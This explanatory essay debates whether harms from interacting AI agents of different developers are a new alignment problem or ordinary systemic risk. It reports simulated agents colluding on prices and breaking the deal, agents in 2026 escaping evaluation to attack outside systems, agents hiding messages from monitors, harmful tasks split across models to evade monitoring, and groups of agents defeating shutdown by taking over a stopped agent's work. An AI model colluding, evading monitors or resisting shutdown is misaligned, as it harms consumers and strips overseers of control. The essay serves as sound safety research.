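# Are the risks of AI agents from different developers interacting a distinct alignment problem or ordinary systemic risk?

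## What the dispute is about

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools and observes the result in a loop, with little human intervention. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, set prices and negotiate purchases, and one company's agents increasingly deal with another's. These agents often run on models from different developers, and no developer can fully test how they will interact because each controls only its own models. Researchers and officials broadly agree that these interactions can cause harm, but they disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some see a new part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Others see familiar market and engineering failures, and still others think agents need their own institutions.

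### A market for bottled drinks

Suppose three retailers in an online market for bottled drinks each leave their pricing to an agent. One agent runs on a model from Anthropic, another on one from OpenAI and the third on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shoppers use agents to buy. The selling agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum price. The buying agents take the first offer that looks good enough, so a seller gains more by answering fast than by offering a better drink. Shoppers pay too much, although no retailer asked its agent to agree on prices with the others and no shopper asked for a quick purchase.

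Both halves of this imaginary example have happened in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

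Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. As customers, GPT-4o always accepted the first proposal it received, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% of cases. Microsoft's researchers warn that this tendency could push businesses to compete on response speed instead of quality. Newer models may accept the first proposal less often.

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here each retailer and each shopper. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* runs an agent built on it. One party can fill two roles, as when a retailer runs its own pricing agent and is both deployer and principal. A shopper who uses a phone company's assistant is only a principal. *Cross-developer interaction* is any case where agents built on different developers' models affect one another, directly or through a shared market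 or system.

*Individual alignment* is the degree to which an agent's preferences match those of its own principal. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) represent the preferences of principal and agent as numbers attached to every possible outcome, rescale both sets to make them comparable, and measure the distance between them. Alignment is 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where û is the principal's rescaled numbers and u is the agent's. The score is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. They measure capability separately, so an agent that shares its principal's preferences but acts on them incompetently still counts as aligned.

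On this definition, the price agreement might not be an alignment failure. If a retailer wants only profit, its agent has served it well, even though shoppers pay more. The agent has failed if the retailer also wanted to stay within the law.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system fails because of the links between its parts, even if each part looks sound on its own. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explain in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. They add that good behaviour by the parts does not guarantee a good effect on the whole.

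An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Each of the three developers in the drinks market could write a sound one for its own model. But each model's setting includes the other two developers' models, so an update to either of them changes the setting and may invalidate the case.

### Who governs the agents

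How much anyone can do about such a market depends on who has authority over its agents. Gradient Institute prepared a study of multi-agent systems for the Australian government and its AI Safety Institute. The study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

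Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. One example is a company's coding agents on a private codebase, where the company can inspect, log or stop any of them. Another is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees had opposing interests as buyers and sellers, but Anthropic trained all the models and ran the whole market.

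Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Each organisation governs its own agents but cannot inspect anyone else's. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

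In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole environment. An agent may meet a counterparty without knowing who runs it or whether it is an AI. A deployer can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or adopt voluntary standards and have its agent deal only with others that follow them. Much of the infrastructure for the second option, such as identity registries and reputation systems, is immature.

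These tiers depend on who governs an agent, not on who trained its model. A company that runs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own office is still in the singular tier, and it can test the combination before relying on it. Most cross-developer interaction still falls in the federated and open tiers, because organisations choose their suppliers separately. A retailer may not know which model its competitor uses. A marketplace could require both to disclose their models and take part in testing, but no one has the authority to require this on the open internet.

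Much of the interaction between different developers' agents has yet to happen. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Most used agents for internal work or narrow tasks with customers. Much of the evidence on cross-developer interaction therefore comes from simulations and older kinds of automation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

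Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the risks from interacting AI agents are distinct from those of single agents. They sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. Both copies had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, and each followed a sound rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

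In *conflict*, the agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. The word here covers lawsuits and wars, but also any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. Suppose several agents share a daily allowance of paid calls to a software service. Each uses it freely for its own task, the allowance runs out before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little.

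*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who should compete. The standard example is petrol stations in Germany. Reid and colleagues report that after stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate.

In the vending machine case, Sol betrayed the other sellers when it broke the price agreement, but it also slightly benefited its customers. How we judge this depends heavily on whose welfare counts.

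### Three senses of "distinct"

Much of the argument over whether these failures are "new" or "distinct" conflates three questions that need separate answers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the Gradient study, states in one passage that none of the failure modes is entirely new, while another passage is headed "Multi-agent systems pose an entirely new set of risks". Both can be right, since a failure can be old in one respect and new in another.

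The question of *origin* is whether harm can occur even when every agent passes its developer's tests and serves its principal. An example from Sourbut and colleagues shows that it can. Two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. Each car values the motorway at 6 and the coast road at 2, but loses 3 on the motorway, or 2 on the coast road, if the other car goes the same way. Each passenger has exactly the same preferences as their car. Whatever the other car does, the motorway is the better choice (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway over many trips, each passenger would average 4. Sourbut and colleagues call this kind of shortfall *welfare regret*, meaning how much better off the group could have been than it was. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large even if every agent is perfectly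 aligned and plays its best available move.

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety does not compose, using pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when alone but unsafe as a system.

These results matter for anyone who writes an assurance case, but ordinary systemic risk has the same origin. In a bank run, each depositor who withdraws early acts sensibly given what the others may do, and together they can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. In the flash crash of 2010, US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, and trading algorithms contributed although no one had programmed them to crash the market. Systemic risk arises this way by definition, so a yes to the question about origin cannot decide between the rival views. The dispute is about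 the other two questions.

The question of *mechanism* is whether the harm runs through traits of AI agents that people and firms lack. One way to test this is to imagine people in the agents' place, with the same goals and information. Three shopkeepers who emailed one another could easily have agreed on a price of $2.15 and then cheated, so the vending machine case looks ordinary. Other cases are harder to imagine with people. Reid and colleagues call some failures "genuinely new" because established safeguards assume a human actor. One flaw in a model can appear in every agent that runs on it, whereas employees make up their own minds. Agents act too fast for a supervisor to step in, their messages can become unreadable to people, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter them.

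Companies and older software share some of these traits. Companies that buy the same software can fail together, and trading algorithms acted faster than their supervisors could respond long before language models existed. AI agents will often differ from them only in degree, but the difference matters if it is large enough to defeat safeguards that work on people and firms.

The question of *remedy* is whether addressing the risks requires changing how agents are trained and tested, or only changing markets and rules. A market operator can pause trading when prices move too fast, or delay the point at which a sale becomes final, without changing any model. Other remedies do change training or testing, such as training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar counterparties or testing several developers' agents together. A law that requires developers to test their agents against one another's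 also belongs in this second group, because it changes testing.

The problem could be distinct in how it arises or in what remedy it needs. Price-fixing among agents may work just as it does among people and still call for changes in training, if penalties on the retailer do too little to alter what its agent does. A flaw that appears in a million copies at once has no close human parallel, but an ordinary trading halt might contain the damage. Anyone who argues that the problem is distinct has to say which sense they mean, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

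### What hangs on the answer

If markets and rules are enough to manage these risks, competition authorities, financial supervisors and marketplace operators have to do the work, and a developer has done most of its part once its own model is sound. Developers have to act together if the solution is training and testing, and they are poorly placed to do so. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva distinguish the alignment problem of a single agent from the "interaction problems" that remain once it is solved. They found no framework that required or even enabled AI laboratories to evaluate how their agents behave together, and proposed neutral test environments for models from different providers.

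Developers can run such tests separately. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which a regulator publishes a set of reference agents and each developer tests its own agent against them. The aim is for any two agents that pass to be compatible with each other, even though nobody has tested them together. This would help where a single update can change two million vehicles overnight. However, it has been proven that no test of this kind can identify every agent that would remain compatible.

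If nobody governs the whole system of interacting agents, regulators and developers may each be unable to act alone. Someone would have to build registries and courts of appeal for agents and their principals to use. After a trading experiment, Anthropic concluded that policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

The answer also affects how research money should be spent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes trustworthy interaction between agents among its priorities. It notes that developers do not train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents, although earlier work on multi-agent learning shows that training can make cooperation more reliable. If such training is the remedy, it deserves a larger share of alignment research, most of which still concerns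 one model at a time. If the remedy lies in markets and rules, the money would do more good in monitoring, incident reporting and trading halts, and alignment researchers could leave the problem largely to experts on how markets fail.

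## The case that this is ordinary systemic risk

People who hold this view can accept that agents which pass every test may still do harm together. Governments guard against bank runs with deposit insurance, without trying to change what depositors want. People who see the risk as ordinary claim that similar tools will work for agents. Their arguments draw on the history of technology, financial markets, aviation and economics, and each relies on conditions that hold in only some of the settings where agents operate.

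### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

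They expect slow change because, once a new model is invented, companies still have to build products on it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign whole plants around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene in between.

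"AI as Normal Technology" treats accidents with AI like accidents with any other product. It holds that developers and deployers have the main responsibility for preventing them, that market forces often give them a reason to, and that regulation should fill the gaps. Companies may still race to cut corners because others bear the harm, as happened in American meatpacking and mining, but the essay argues that such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Engineers can also limit damage with established methods, such as giving software only the permissions it needs and making its actions reversible.

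In the essay, misalignment means that an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call its catastrophic form "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

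The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's discussion of misuse bears more directly on interacting agents. A criminal who plans a phishing attack might ask a model to collect public information about an employee, and then to write that person a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model may be unable to detect how the criminal will combine the results. The essay therefore places the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. On this reasoning, the proof that safety does not compose supports the view that this is ordinary systemic risk, because if making each agent safe cannot make the group safe, much of the protection has to come from the setting in which the agents interact.

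Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of protection *resilience*. It means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also want several competing models in use, because attackers can exploit a flaw in a dominant one everywhere at once, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the drinks market, resilience might mean spending limits, refunds and a quick way to suspend a seller, whichever model it uses.

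Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of this view after agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet and attacked other organisations' systems in 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would achieve more in *AI control* (security measures that restrict agents) than in alignment, although they do not consider control a solved problem.

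Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that existing institutions "need serious reforms" and that resilience is the most neglected defence. "Ordinary" in this sense describes the kind of remedy, which may still be hard to put in place. Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

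The argument depends on people having time to react. The 2026 incidents pose a difficulty for it because they happened before deployment, when the original essay predicted little harm. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the incidents came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is a fair description of 2026, but agents that hid their traces better would give less warning.

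The argument also depends on being able to hold someone responsible, and on this point the Knight First Amendment Institute essay raises the best objection to its own case. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media algorithms are so hard to trace that researchers still dispute them, and neither markets nor regulators have dealt with them well. Overcharging in the drinks market is more like the social media case, because sellers' and buyers' agents both contributed to it and no shopper could easily tell what a fair price would have been. Narayanan and Kapoor propose gathering evidence and requiring transparency early, while a new use of AI is still taking shape. A marketplace's operator could do this by logging every offer, but nobody is responsible for keeping such a log on the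 open internet.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems caused harm together, with no single culprit, long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet (2010). The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348 (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

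The trouble began when an investment firm used a program to sell a very large number of futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them with each other. This pushed up the volume, so the first program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Prices collapsed, and the collapse spread to individual shares. One lesson from the official report, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that high trading volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (how easily people can trade without moving the price).

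The futures exchange's automatic safeguard helped to stop the fall by halting trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, approved *circuit breakers* for individual shares. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. These circuit breakers were later replaced by price bands, which block trades too far from the recent price.

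These measures acted on the market without changing the trading programs. Nobody had to know the programs' objectives or test each program against all the others. This is the precedent's main attraction for anyone worried about AI agents, because a halt works the same way whether or not anyone understands the program. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the circuit breakers as an example of how regulation can follow when automation reaches a new and consequential area.

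A halt requires someone who can see the whole market and has the power to stop it. US share trading passes through a limited number of venues under one regulator, and a large online marketplace for agents might be similar. But agents that deal directly with one another across the internet have no exchange to close. Finding the people responsible can be slow even in a closely supervised market. Regulators published their main findings on the 2010 flash crash within five months, but US prosecutors took five years to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had added to the selling pressure.

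The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some systems, however good the safeguards, because small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee and spread too fast for anyone to step in. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, applies this argument to AI agents. Agents are fast and unpredictable, and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex, so Jackson thinks we should expect "normal AI accidents" as a permanent feature of life.

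Defenders of the ordinary view can accept all of this. Perrow's theory is about industrial technology in general, and Jackson's answer to it is resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. Jackson points to plausible incidents that would each cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe, although enough of them could cancel out the benefits of AI.

The reply is convincing where people can undo the damage. A share price can recover, and an exchange can cancel a trade. But if one company's agent leaks another company's trade secrets or deletes its only copy of a database, a halt five seconds later would not undo the harm. The flash crash is therefore a good guide to agents that trade and make payments through a common venue, but a weaker one to agents that can make irreversible changes to computer systems.

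### Certifying to a shared interface

Aircraft manufacturers cannot test their planes against every other plane that might cross their path, so aviation relies on published standards. The standard for TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, specifies which signals a unit must send and how it must respond to those it receives. When two planes come too close, their units exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each manufacturer tests its unit against the standard, and any two approved units should then work together.

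On 1 July 2002 that arrangement failed over the German town of Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* recounts that a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were at the same altitude and on course to collide. The equipment correctly instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At almost the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev to descend.

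The controller repeated the order 14 seconds later, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The crew descended without telling the controller that their equipment had instructed them to climb, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their equipment had instructed. The planes collided about half a minute after the second order. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

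The two units had worked together as designed. In practice, the standard had not settled whether a crew should obey the equipment or the controller when they disagreed. According to DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk*, European officials said international rules already gave the equipment priority, but Russian officials said they expected their pilots to weigh both instructions and decide for themselves. The journalist David Learmount also reported that none of the airlines contacted regularly practised a case in which a controller's order reversed the equipment's instruction.

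This was miscoordination, as in the driving experiment with GPT-3.5. Everyone involved wanted to avoid a collision, and the danger came from mixing two rules. The investigation report of May 2004 concluded that the only procedure allowed should be for crews to follow the equipment immediately and then tell the controller, and that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules so that the equipment's instruction takes precedence, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* describes. Engineers also changed the equipment to handle cases where it must reverse an instruction. The Swiss air traffic service required at least two controllers at their stations, because one had been working alone that night while the other took a break.

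The same approach could work for some agents. Developers might agree on a fixed format for offers, orders and cancellations, and on which instruction an agent should follow when a marketplace and its principal disagree. Each developer could then test its agent against the standard without access to anyone else's model. But the approach needs an interface that can be specified in advance and a body that can impose one rule on everyone. Aviation had both, and it still took 16 months after the Überlingen accident to change the rule. Two Japan Airlines planes had nearly collided in 2001, which was an earlier warning, and Japanese investigators asked for the same change eleven days after the Überlingen accident.

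Agents usually have a much less predictable interface. TCAS units exchange a few types of message, whereas language-model agents can say anything to each other, and an update can change how an agent responds without changing the format of its messages. A supporter of certification can reply that the standard could cover only what agents can do, not what they say. Agents could then talk freely but complete a purchase only through a fixed form with a price cap and a cooling-off period. This would limit the damage from many failures, including some that nobody foresaw.

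The restriction helps less when the agents' goals differ. The units on both planes served the same purpose, and neither could gain by misleading the other. Sellers in the drinks market can gain by fixing prices, and every order at $2.15 would fit the approved form. A common format might make it easier for them to check that the others were keeping to the agreement. Interface certification therefore works well against miscoordination, but it leaves collusion mostly to competition law.

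### Making bargains cheap

A more optimistic argument is that agents could reduce systemic risk. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining took no time, effort or money, people could settle many of the harms they do to one another by private agreement, and both sides would gain.

Suppose a delivery firm can save $3 by sending its van down a shortcut, but the fumes would do $5 of harm to a family on that street. If the family has a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them at least $5 to use the shortcut, so the van goes round. If the firm has a right to use the street, the family can offer it $4 to stay away, which leaves both better off. The van goes round in both cases, and the initial right affects only who pays.

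Now suppose that finding the firm, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal costs the family $3. The firm will not accept less than $3 to stay away, so the family would have to pay at least $6 to avoid $5 of harm. They give up, and the van takes the short cut. Economists call the costs of arranging and enforcing a deal *transaction costs*. They are one reason governments ban or tax harmful activities instead of leaving people to negotiate.

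Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks capable agents could remove most of these costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines a personal agent that knows a family has a child with asthma and charges diesel vehicles a fee to enter their street. He also imagines thousands of residents' agents joining together within moments to bargain with a polluting factory. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) predict in *The Coasean singularity?* that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, and Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the UK research funding agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" them.

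Such bargains would address the losses that remain when every agent serves its principal well. In the motorway example from Sourbut and colleagues, where each passenger gets only 3, the first car could pay the second 2 to take the coast road. Each would then end up with 4 (6 minus 2 for the first, 2 plus 2 for the second), with no change to either car's goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has likewise suggested that coordination among aligned AIs would resemble coordination among people, who use contracts for the same purpose.

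But once the second car has the money, it would gain 1 by cheating and taking the motorway anyway. The bargain works only if the cars can identify each other and something makes the promise binding, such as an escrow service that holds the payment until the end of the trip. Krier accepts this and gives the state a permanent role in enforcing contracts and deciding who starts with which rights. He also excludes catastrophic dangers, such as the release of a deadly virus, from bargaining, because someone who wants to cause that kind of harm is not looking for a deal.

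Krier suggests a way to discourage people from demanding an absurd price in the hope of a bigger payment. Neighbours could each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would combine these into a single offer to the developer of a new building. Everyone would receive the same payment if the deal went through, so exaggerating would mostly risk losing the deal. No similar mechanism protects people outside the agreement. Easy bargaining lets residents unite against a factory, but it also lets sellers unite against shoppers, as the vending machine agents did using only email. Eric Drexler has argued that a varied population of AI systems would find collusion hard, but Krier's proposal makes agreement among varied agents as easy as possible. Competition authorities would still have to decide which coalitions to allow.

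Agents may also serve someone other than the person using them. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* about "shadow principals" such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests can shape what an agent does. Krier expects competition to deal with this because users can abandon a disloyal agent for a better one, but they can do so only if they notice the disloyalty. A shopper whose agent accepts the first offer doesn't see the better offers it ignored.

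Imas and Krishnan tested whether agents would find these bargains without help. Each agent started with one good and succeeded if it got a different one that it wanted. Two agents could barter easily, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. One difficulty is that 12 agents form 66 possible pairs, and a useful trade may need a chain of several pairs. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and the agents never began to use the IOUs as money, even though they could explain in conversation why money would be useful. When Imas and Krishnan gave them an exchange with money, bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

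Stronger models might barter better, but the result counts against the hope that easy communication is enough. It fits better with the wider claim that familiar remedies will work, since the agents successfully used money and an exchange, two of the oldest remedies, as soon as they had them. But the agents did not build the exchange themselves. In a marketplace, the operator can supply one and enforce the trades. Where nobody governs the agents, Krier's argument depends on someone doing both before the bargaining can begin.

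## The case that this is a distinct alignment problem

People who think the problem is distinct can support trading halts, fixed order forms and enforceable contracts, all of which leave the agents unchanged. But they also argue that a developer or deployer should be able to show that an agent is safe enough before anyone relies on it, and that the usual ways of showing this stop working once the agent deals with other developers' agents. If they are right, part of the remedy has to be a change in how developers train and test agents.

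### The claim and a concession

Hammond and colleagues argue that interacting agents pose different risks from single agents or less advanced technology, so work on those other risks will not necessarily address the new ones. Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. A group of agents can also acquire dangerous capabilities or goals that nobody could attribute to any one member. Krier, who hopes that agents will avoid many harms by bargaining, is one of the paper's 44 authors, although being an author did not require endorsing every claim.

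Besides miscoordination, conflict and collusion, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- *information asymmetries*: agents know things that others do not;
- *network effects*: a small change in a few agents can alter the behaviour of the whole group;
- *selection pressures*: training and competition can favour bad traits;
- *destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops;
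- *commitment and trust*: agents cannot make promises that others believe;
- *emergent agency*: a group can have goals or abilities that its members lack;
- *multi-agent security*: attackers find new openings.

Much of this list could also apply to banks, and Hammond and colleagues concede that the factors "are not specific to AI systems". But they argue that AI systems differ enough from people and companies that each risk takes a different form and needs different solutions. For example, a developer pays once to train a model and can then run millions of copies. Their proposed solutions include training methods in which agents reward one another for cooperating, but they also draw on financial market regulation.

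Reid and colleagues still give a reason to involve alignment researchers. Many of the failures they examined are group versions of problems that AI safety researchers already study in single models, such as agents that hide messages from their monitors or drift into a language people cannot read. This overlap does not show that the problem is new. The stronger argument that it is distinct concerns what a developer can prove.

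### Other developers' agents as part of the setting

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that a safety case covers a system only "for a specific purpose and operating context". A lift's safety case might cover eight passengers and regular maintenance. It would not cover twenty passengers, but the manufacturer can post a limit and fit a sensor that stops an overloaded lift from moving.

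An AI agent operates in a setting that its deployer only partly controls. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of a company called RobotCorp, which builds an agent on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, but not for the underlying model, the internet or the law, all of which its safety case relies on. The paper also recommends that the description of a system record how the system can change over the period the safety claim covers.

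RobotCorp at least chose its supplier and can ask Google for evidence, whereas a retailer in the drinks market did not choose its competitors' suppliers. If Anthropic wanted to show that its model could safely run a shop in competition with agents built on OpenAI's and Moonshot AI's models, it would have to describe those agents as part of the setting, which would be harder than describing a lift's passengers.

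Anthropic could not see what the other agents were trying to achieve. It has no access to OpenAI's training data or to the competing retailer's private instructions, and even OpenAI cannot read a model's goals directly. Until cheating becomes advantageous, an agent told to win by any means may look just like one told to keep good relations. In the vending machine simulation, the same agent proposed the price agreement and then broke it.

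The description would also go out of date whenever a competitor updated its agent, which it has no duty to announce.

Finally, the other agents respond to changes in Anthropic's, whereas a lift's passengers do not get heavier when the manufacturer fits a stronger cable. If Anthropic made its agent more trusting, the others might start to exploit it, and if it made the agent warier, they might stop offering good deals. So even if every other developer froze its models, Anthropic could not safely reuse its old test results after updating its own, because the other agents were reacting to the old version in those tests.

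Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases are therefore circular, because each depends on how the other company's agent behaves. Engineers can break such a circle if each side guarantees a fixed behaviour, as manufacturers of collision-avoidance equipment do when they build to a common standard. Developers of general-purpose language models can rarely give that guarantee. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, concludes that whether a single model behaves well still matters, but is "the wrong size" of question once agents with different owners routinely interact.

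### Counting the combinations

Secrecy makes it difficult, though not impossible, to test different developers' agents together. Anyone can pay to use a released model, which is how Andon Labs put three developers' models into one simulation. But a developer cannot do this with a competitor's unreleased model, so two developers that plan to release in the same month will each test against a model that is about to be replaced. Developers also cannot see the *wrapper*, the software that a deployer puts around a model to give it instructions, tools and memory.

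The number of combinations is the other obstacle. Suppose ten models are in common use and deployers run each in five kinds of wrapper, making 50 types of agent. Any type can meet another type or a copy of itself, so there are 1,275 possible pairings (50 × 51 ÷ 2), 22,100 groups of three (50 × 51 × 52 ÷ 6), and 292,825 groups of four.

When one developer updates its model, five of the 50 types change, so 240 pairings and 5,885 groups of three need new tests. Once all ten developers have released an update, every earlier result is out of date.

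A well-funded laboratory could run 1,275 simulated negotiations without much trouble, but detecting rare failures takes many more. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, a tester needs about 3,000 runs of each combination. For a single task, that comes to 3.8 million runs for all the pairings and 66 million for all the groups of three. A real market may have hundreds of agents and many kinds of task.

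Developers test interacting agents far less than these obstacles would allow. When they release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes the model and reports the results of safety tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson found almost no tests of interacting agents in these cards. As of August, the only examples were some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated vending machine businesses. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to promote this kind of research and also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, but others can easily check the claim.

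Secrecy cannot explain this gap, because a developer can always test a model with copies of itself and with its competitors' released models. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the problem is distinct, since it may only show that developers have neglected ordinary engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that deployers test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. A company that sets up all the agents in a system can follow this advice, but a retailer can only partly follow it when its agent interacts with a stranger's agent online.

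### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

Anderson argues that many safety properties can hold for each agent in a group but not for the group as a whole, and that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. If so, combinations of agents need testing even when each agent is safe on its own.

One of the properties is *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond which shows that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. For example, several agents might each stop immediately when told to, but also have a sensible instruction to pick up any task another agent leaves unfinished. If someone stops one agent, a second will take over its work, and if they stop the second, a third will take over, even though no agent resists being stopped.

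Another is how easily people can monitor an agent. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who show that watching each agent separately fails when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, as hackers did with Claude in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example has the same structure. Anderson concludes that many current methods of monitoring, evaluation and alignment will not simply carry over to groups of agents.

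A single company can respond by monitoring all its agents together, but this is among the best examples of a safeguard that works for one developer and fails across several. Suppose a criminal gives one part of the task to an agent from OpenAI, another to one from Google and a third to one from Moonshot AI. Each developer sees one request that looks harmless, and can't find the other two in its own logs however carefully it checks. To detect the pattern, the developers would have to share information about their users' requests, or someone else would have to see all three parts.

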